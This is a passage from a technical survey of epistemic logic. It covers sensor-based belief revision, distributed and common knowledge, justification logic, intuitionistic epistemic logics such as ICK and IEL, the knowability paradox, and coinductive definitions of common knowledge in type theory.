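Removing any one source except r₂ restores consistency. Without the goal of driving considerately, the car changes lane. Without the goal of driving fast, it brakes. But we could equally well remove o₁, the front radar. The remaining seven sources then imply that the car neither brakes nor changes lane, and hence that the lane is not blocked. "The lane is not blocked" is therefore justifiable, so by Hagemann's definition the car does not believe that the lane is blocked, even though its radar indicates that it is and no other sensor disagrees. The only evidence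 against the radar is the user's goals of driving fast and considerately. Hagemann noticed a similar oddity in line 5, where rules and goals help to justify a claim about the size of a gap, and took it as a reason to order the sources. Ranking observations above goals would block both conclusions, but the ranking has to come from outside the logic.

### Pooling belief bases

All these methods keep or discard a source as a whole. *A Logic of Explicit and Implicit Distributed Belief* (2020) instead works with the individual formulas in the members' belief bases. A group has an explicit distributed belief in φ if at least one member's base contains φ, and an implicit one if φ follows from the members' bases taken together. If Ann's base contains only p and Bob's only p → q, the group has explicit distributed beliefs in p and p → q, and an implicit one in q. The union of the members' beliefs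 was too weak to define distributed knowledge, but here it supplies the premises from which q follows.

The paper also studies a variant that keeps the group's beliefs consistent, based on earlier work on merging belief bases. When we work with formulas, we can discard less. If we remove only the two speed readings from the sensors' pooled base, "close" and "wide" both remain, and the car can conclude that the other car is close and wide. This is reasonable if each reading can go wrong separately. If a wrong speed means that the lidar has been tracking a different car, its width reading is worthless too, and discarding the whole source is safer.

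### The two directions of inheritance

Ghari's axiom t:_i φ → t:_D φ and Artemov's inheritance axiom, t:φ → K_i φ, work in opposite directions. A group inherits whatever any of its members can justify, whereas every agent inherits whatever public evidence justifies. If we leave out the terms, we can compare them directly:

| | A group inherits from its members | Every agent inherits from public evidence |
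|---|---|---|
| Axiom | K_i φ → D φ | J φ → K_i φ |
| Relation for D or J | contained in every agent's relation | contains every agent's relation |
| Standard notion | Distributed knowledge, from the largest relation allowed | Common knowledge, from the smallest reflexive and transitive relation allowed |
| Explicit belief in φ | At least one member's base contains φ. | Everyone's base contains φ and the statement that φ is an explicit common belief. |

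Neither axiom forces the relation to be the standard one, but only for J does this change the theorems.

Both axioms cannot in general hold for the same evidence. If Ann's evidence for p passed to the group, and everyone inherited what the group's evidence justifies, Bob would know p as soon as Ann had evidence for it, but at world 11 he does not know p. Ghari accepts the downward direction only for a group with a single member, where it is harmless. So it does not follow from [s·t]:_D q that Ann or Bob knows q, even though the term s·t contains everything needed to justify q.

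## What becomes of these notions in constructive logic?

Justified common knowledge, J φ, is constructive in the sense that the realization theorem lets us replace J with explicit evidence. But the logic around J is classical, so J φ ∨ ¬J φ is a theorem even when nobody can say whether there is shared evidence for φ. Constructive logic proper (intuitionistic logic) lets us assert "φ or ψ" only if we can prove one of the two, so we cannot assume "φ or not φ".

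Logicians have adapted epistemic logic to constructive logic in two ways. One keeps the usual axioms of knowledge and changes only the underlying logic, so most known results about common knowledge still hold. The other starts from the idea that a statement is true only if it has a proof, which makes every true statement common knowledge.

### Knowledge at successive stages

Intuitionistic logic explains "and", "or" and "if … then" in terms of proofs:

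- A proof of φ ∧ ψ is a proof of φ together with a proof of ψ.
- A proof of φ ∨ ψ is a proof of one of them.
- A proof of φ → ψ is a method that turns any proof of φ into a proof of ψ.
- A proof of ¬φ is a method that turns any proof of φ into a contradiction.

In 1965 Kripke gave this logic its own possible-worlds models. The worlds are stages of information, and a statement that is true at one stage stays true at all later stages. The negation ¬φ is true at a stage only if φ is false there and at every later stage. The implication φ → ψ is true at a stage only if ψ is true whenever φ is, both there and at every later stage.

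Jäger and Marti's *Intuitionistic common knowledge or belief* adds agents to these models. Each agent has an accessibility relation, and K_i and C have their usual truth conditions. A single condition connects the relations with the order of the stages: an agent considers a world possible at a later stage only if they already did so earlier, so agents never lose knowledge.

Suppose Ann finds a proof of p at stage 2 and shows it to Bob at stage 3.

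| Stage | Is p true? | Stages Ann considers possible | Stages Bob considers possible | Who knows p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | nobody |
| 2 | yes | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Ann |
| 3 | yes | 3 | 3 | both, and it is common knowledge |

At stage 2, p is true but Bob does not know it, so p → K_B p fails. *Intuitionistic Common Knowledge* (Zenger, 2026) interprets such models as describing mathematicians, who may be unaware of a theorem that someone else has proved.

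Bob does not know p at stage 2, but ¬K_B p is false there because he knows p at stage 3. No other formula can express his ignorance either, since any formula true at stage 2 is still true at stage 3. For the same reason, neither C p nor ¬C p is true at stages 1 and 2. In constructive logic, the Moore sentence p ∧ ¬K_B p means that p has a proof and that Bob can never know p.

### What survives of common knowledge

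Jäger and Marti show that C φ still holds exactly when E φ, E²φ, E³φ and so on all hold, and that it is still the greatest fixed point. The classical arguments carry over because they rely only on chains of links between worlds. The fixed-point axiom and the induction rule also stay the same. They call the resulting logic ICK and prove that it is complete, meaning that its theorems are exactly the formulas true at every world of every model that meets their condition. If we add axiom T, the same holds for those models in which every world has a link to itself.

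Like the classical proof, the constructive proof builds a finite model for each formula out of the formula's own parts. Its worlds are "prime" sets, which contain φ or ψ whenever they contain φ ∨ ψ, but may leave some formulas undecided. These replace the maximal consistent sets of the classical proof, which contain either φ or ¬φ for every relevant φ and can no longer serve as worlds.

Zenger extends the completeness theorem to agents who satisfy S4 or S5 and shows that a computer can decide in exponential time whether a formula is a theorem. Zenger also gives proof systems for these logics that need no separate induction rule because, as in the classical systems described earlier, proofs can contain loops.

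When the agents' logic is S4 or weaker, ICK has the disjunction property, meaning that if φ ∨ ψ is a theorem, then φ is a theorem or ψ is. If neither is a theorem, then φ is false at some stage of one model and ψ is false at some stage of another. We can place the two models side by side and add a new stage before both. Formulas that are true at a stage stay true at later stages, so neither φ nor ψ can be true at the new stage. Therefore φ ∨ ψ is false there and is not a theorem. It follows that C p ∨ ¬C p is not a theorem, because neither C p nor ¬C p is.

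S5 breaks this pattern. It requires every stage to have a link to itself, and Jäger and Marti's condition then gives each stage a link to every later one. S5 also requires links to run both ways, so agents can never rule out an earlier stage and can know only what was true from the start. Zenger calls them "hyper-skeptical" because they distrust every theorem proved later. If Ann satisfied S5, she would still consider stage 1 possible after finding her proof, and so would not know p. At any stage, such agents either know φ already or never will, which makes K_i φ ∨ ¬K_i φ and C φ ∨ ¬C φ theorems. S5 is therefore a poor choice for agents who learn by proving things, although it was the natural choice for the classical example of Ann and Bob.

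Zenger's translation recovers the classical logic of common knowledge for S5 agents from the intuitionistic one. It puts ¬¬ in front of a formula and after every K_i and C in it, so that C p → p becomes ¬¬(C ¬¬p → p). A formula is a theorem of the classical logic exactly when its translation is a theorem of the intuitionistic one. Zenger leaves open whether something similar is possible for weaker logics.

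### Knowledge as verification

In ICK, the meaning of K_i is the one it has in classical logic. Artemov and Protopopescu (2014), in *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic*, ask what knowledge should mean if truth itself requires a proof. Their answer is that an agent knows φ when it has been verified that φ has a proof, even if the verification doesn't supply that proof. Their logic, IEL, adds three axioms to intuitionistic logic. One is axiom K, and the other two are:

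| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| φ → K φ | Whatever is true is known. |
| K φ → ¬¬φ | Whatever is known cannot be false. |

In classical logic, φ → K φ would make the agent omniscient. In constructive logic, it requires only a method for turning any proof of φ into a proof of K φ. Checking the proof is such a method, because it verifies that φ has a proof. The checker principle for justification terms, t:φ → !t:(t:φ), relies on the same idea.

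Axiom T, K φ → φ, would require a method for turning any verification of φ into a proof of φ. Artemov and Protopopescu argue that no such method exists. Most mathematicians know Fermat's Last Theorem on the authority of experts and could not produce a proof. In cryptography, a "zero-knowledge protocol" can convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it. If your wallet disappears on the subway and there is a cut in your bag, you know that somebody stole it, but a constructive proof of this would have to identify the thief.

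The weaker axiom K φ → ¬¬φ still excludes knowledge of falsehoods. Given φ → K φ, it is equivalent to the claim that nobody knows a contradiction. If K φ and ¬φ were both true, K ¬φ would be true as well, and the agent would know both φ and ¬φ. Axioms 4 and 5, much disputed in the classical setting, follow from φ → K φ if we replace φ with K φ and ¬K φ, respectively.

In the models for IEL, the only stages an agent considers possible are the present one and later ones, though not necessarily all of them. A statement that is true now is true at all those stages, so the agent knows it. With axiom T, ICK instead requires the agent to consider every later stage possible, and allows the agent to consider others possible too. If we imposed both requirements, the stages the agent considers possible would be exactly the present one and all later ones, and K φ would be equivalent to φ.

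### Several agents who know whatever is true

Artemov and Protopopescu's logic has only one agent. Balbiani (2025), in *Intuitionistic modal logics*, gives versions for several agents in which φ → D_G φ holds for every group G, including groups of one. These versions have no operator for common knowledge, and there seems to be no published version of IEL that does. The results in the rest of this subsection are therefore our own extension of IEL. If we add C with its fixed-point axiom and induction rule, we can argue as follows:

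1. φ → K_i φ is an axiom for every agent i.
2. φ → E φ follows from line 1.
3. φ → C φ follows by the induction rule.

Every true statement is therefore common knowledge. We can also show that mutual knowledge is always common knowledge:

1. E φ → E E φ is line 2 above, with E φ in place of φ.
2. E φ → E(φ ∧ E φ) follows from line 1.
3. E φ → C φ follows by the induction rule.

So once everyone knows φ, all the higher levels of mutual knowledge follow. The logic therefore cannot describe neighbours who have all seen the vandalism but do not know that the others have. However, everyone may know that everyone knows φ without everyone knowing φ, because knowledge in IEL does not satisfy axiom T.

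The order of the notions of group knowledge changes too. In classical logic, C φ was the strongest notion and φ the weakest. Now we have

φ → C φ → K_i φ → D φ → ¬¬φ,

where the last arrow requires an assumption about groups that we will come to shortly. Truth has moved from the weak end to the strong end because it now requires a proof. In classical logic, ¬¬φ is equivalent to φ, so all these notions would be the same.

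The agents can still differ in which unproved propositions they know. Suppose there are two stages and p is true only at the second. At the first stage, Ann considers only the second possible, while Bob considers both possible. Then Ann knows p and Bob does not. But K_A p is true at both stages, so Bob knows that Ann knows p.

This is hard to reconcile with the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which an expert's testimony is enough for knowledge. If Bob knows that Ann has verified p, he should be able to rely on her. But suppose we add the principle K_B K_A φ → K_B φ to allow this. The axiom φ → K_B φ gives K_A φ → K_B K_A φ, so we get K_A φ → K_B φ. If we add the principle for every pair of agents, they all know exactly the same things.

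### Truth or a stated justification

The inheritance axiom, t:φ → K_i φ, also leads to common knowledge, but it requires a justification t. In our original classical example, q is true at world 11, where neither Ann nor Bob knows it. The inheritance axiom allows this as long as no shared term justifies q. The axiom φ → K_i φ rules this case out, because it requires only that q be true.

The two principles are closer than they look. Artemov and Protopopescu translate IEL into a classical logic with two operators: □, which means "it is provable that", and V, which means "it is verified that". The translation puts □ in front of every part of a formula, as Gödel did for intuitionistic logic. For a basic statement p, the formula p → K p becomes □(□p → □V□p). To derive this, we need the axiom

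□φ → V φ.

This has the same form as the connection principle, J φ → K_i φ, and □, like J, satisfies the S4 axioms. So from a classical point of view, φ → K φ contains an unwritten "it is provable that" in front of φ. The inheritance axiom makes explicit which evidence supports φ.

*Access-based Intuitionistic Knowledge* makes proof explicit in a different way, with the principle □φ → K_i φ, where □φ means that φ has been proved. An agent knows φ if they have gained access to a proof of it, and this knowledge satisfies axiom T. Unlike in IEL, an agent who knows φ ∨ ψ must also know φ or know ψ, since a proof of a disjunction includes a proof of one side.

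### Common knowledge without communication

Suppose Ann proves p alone in her office. According to φ → C φ, p is then common knowledge between her and Bob before she has told anyone. This seems absurd, since two generals can't make a plan common knowledge however many messages they exchange.

For a single agent, the same worry is known as the knowability paradox. Alonzo Church discovered the argument, which Frederic Fitch reported:

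1. Suppose that every truth can be known.
2. If p were true and not known, then p ∧ ¬K p would be a truth, and so could be known.
3. Nobody can know p ∧ ¬K p, because it is a Moore sentence.
4. So every truth is already known.

Many philosophers think intuitionists are committed to line 1, so the argument appears to refute intuitionism. Timothy Williamson replied that intuitionistic logic yields only p → ¬¬K p. Artemov and Protopopescu accept the stronger p → K p and deny that it is paradoxical. It means that we can turn a proof of p into a verification that p has a proof, not that all truths are known in the classical sense, where something can be true without anybody having a proof.

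Whether this reply succeeds depends on what it takes for a proof to exist and what it takes to know something. Artemov and Protopopescu discuss three combinations:

| When a proof exists | What K φ requires | Does φ → K φ hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has it, as Brouwer and Heyting assumed. | The agent actually knows φ. | yes |
| It exists timelessly, as Dag Prawitz and Per Martin-Löf hold. | The agent could know φ under suitable conditions. | yes |
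| It exists timelessly. | The agent actually knows φ. | no, but it is possible for the agent to know φ |

They adopt the first. With more than one agent, it is no longer clear whose proof makes p true. If Ann's proof is enough, then p → K_B p has no justification, because we can check her proof without learning whether Bob has seen it. If p is true only when everyone has the proof, the principle holds, but this assumes the same publicity as the inheritance axiom. On the second combination, no communication is necessary, because C p describes only what people could know. The generals can't base an attack on that, since each has to know what the other will actually do.

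Williamson also objected that checking a proof at noon shows that p has been proved by noon, while checking the same proof an hour later shows something different, so there may be no uniform method for turning proofs of p into proofs of K p. Artemov and Protopopescu answer that when we check a proof does not affect whether it is correct. This reply is fair for one agent but less convincing for several, because K_B p is about Bob in particular, and it matters who checked the proof.

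### Pooling constructive knowledge

Distributed knowledge fits easily into the models for ICK. If each agent considers fewer worlds possible at later stages, the group does too when it pools its information, so distributed knowledge also persists. Jäger and Marti proposed a logic with one distributed knowledge operator for all the agents. Murai and Sano generalized this to an operator for each group in *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic with Distributed Knowledge* and proved completeness for six logics, from K to S4. They later added public announcements in *Intuitionistic Public Announcement Logic with Distributed Knowledge* (2024).

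In IEL, unlike in classical logic, pooling knowledge can lead to a contradiction, because an agent need not consider the present stage possible. Suppose the stages are 0, 1, 2, … without end. At each stage, Ann considers possible only the even-numbered stages from that stage on, and Bob only the odd-numbered ones. Each considers some stage possible, as IEL requires, but no stage is possible for both. Every formula is therefore distributed knowledge, including p ∧ ¬p.

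Yet Ann and Bob would never reach a contradiction by telling each other everything they know. Whatever either of them knows at stage n is true at stage n + 1, because n + 1 is either the first stage that agent considers possible or a later one. The intersection therefore gives them information that no conversation could, as it did in the lamp example with Carol and Dan.

Su, Murai and Sano (2021) were the first of these logicians to combine distributed knowledge with IEL, in *On Artemov and Protopopescu's Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic Expanded with Distributed Knowledge*. Balbiani's logic of knowledge excludes cases like the one above by requiring every group's pooled information, not just each agent's own, to leave some world open. We needed this assumption for D φ → ¬¬φ.

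Balbiani also adds a separate operator for "φ is compatible with what the group knows". In classical logic we can define this as ¬D ¬φ, but in intuitionistic logic neither operator is definable from the other.

### Infinite proofs in a computer

Type theory is a form of constructive logic in which a proof is an object that a computer can store and check. We can define common knowledge directly in type theory by using a coinductive definition. Most definitions in type theory are inductive and describe how to build an object in finitely many steps. A coinductive definition instead describes what we can extract from an object, which may be infinite. From a proof of C φ we can extract a proof that everyone knows φ, then a proof of the next level, and so on without end. The operations head and tail for common evidence work in a similar way. A computer can store a proof of C φ as a program that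 produces the proof of each level on demand.

Baston and Capretta (2018), in *The Coinductive Formulation of Common Knowledge*, prove that this definition is equivalent to the one that uses reachable worlds. They also compare accessibility relations with knowledge operators on events that obey principles like those of S5. To make the two approaches equivalent, they had to add a condition on how the operators treat semantic entailment. Earlier work had not identified this condition.

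The earlier example of the world ∞ showed that agents may know each of infinitely many events without knowing that they all occur, in which case no relation describes their knowledge. The classical S5 axioms for operators on events exclude this possibility, so classical logicians had little reason to notice the gap. But the standard proof assumes that an event is the complement of its own complement. This amounts to inferring φ from ¬¬φ, which constructive logic does not allow.

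Capretta's *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality* uses the coinductive definition of common knowledge to prove Aumann's theorem in the proof assistant Coq. The theorem states that common knowledge of rationality implies the backward-induction outcome. Coq checks that this follows from the definitions it is given, so the proof does not settle Stalnaker's disagreement with Aumann, which is about which definition of rationality is right.
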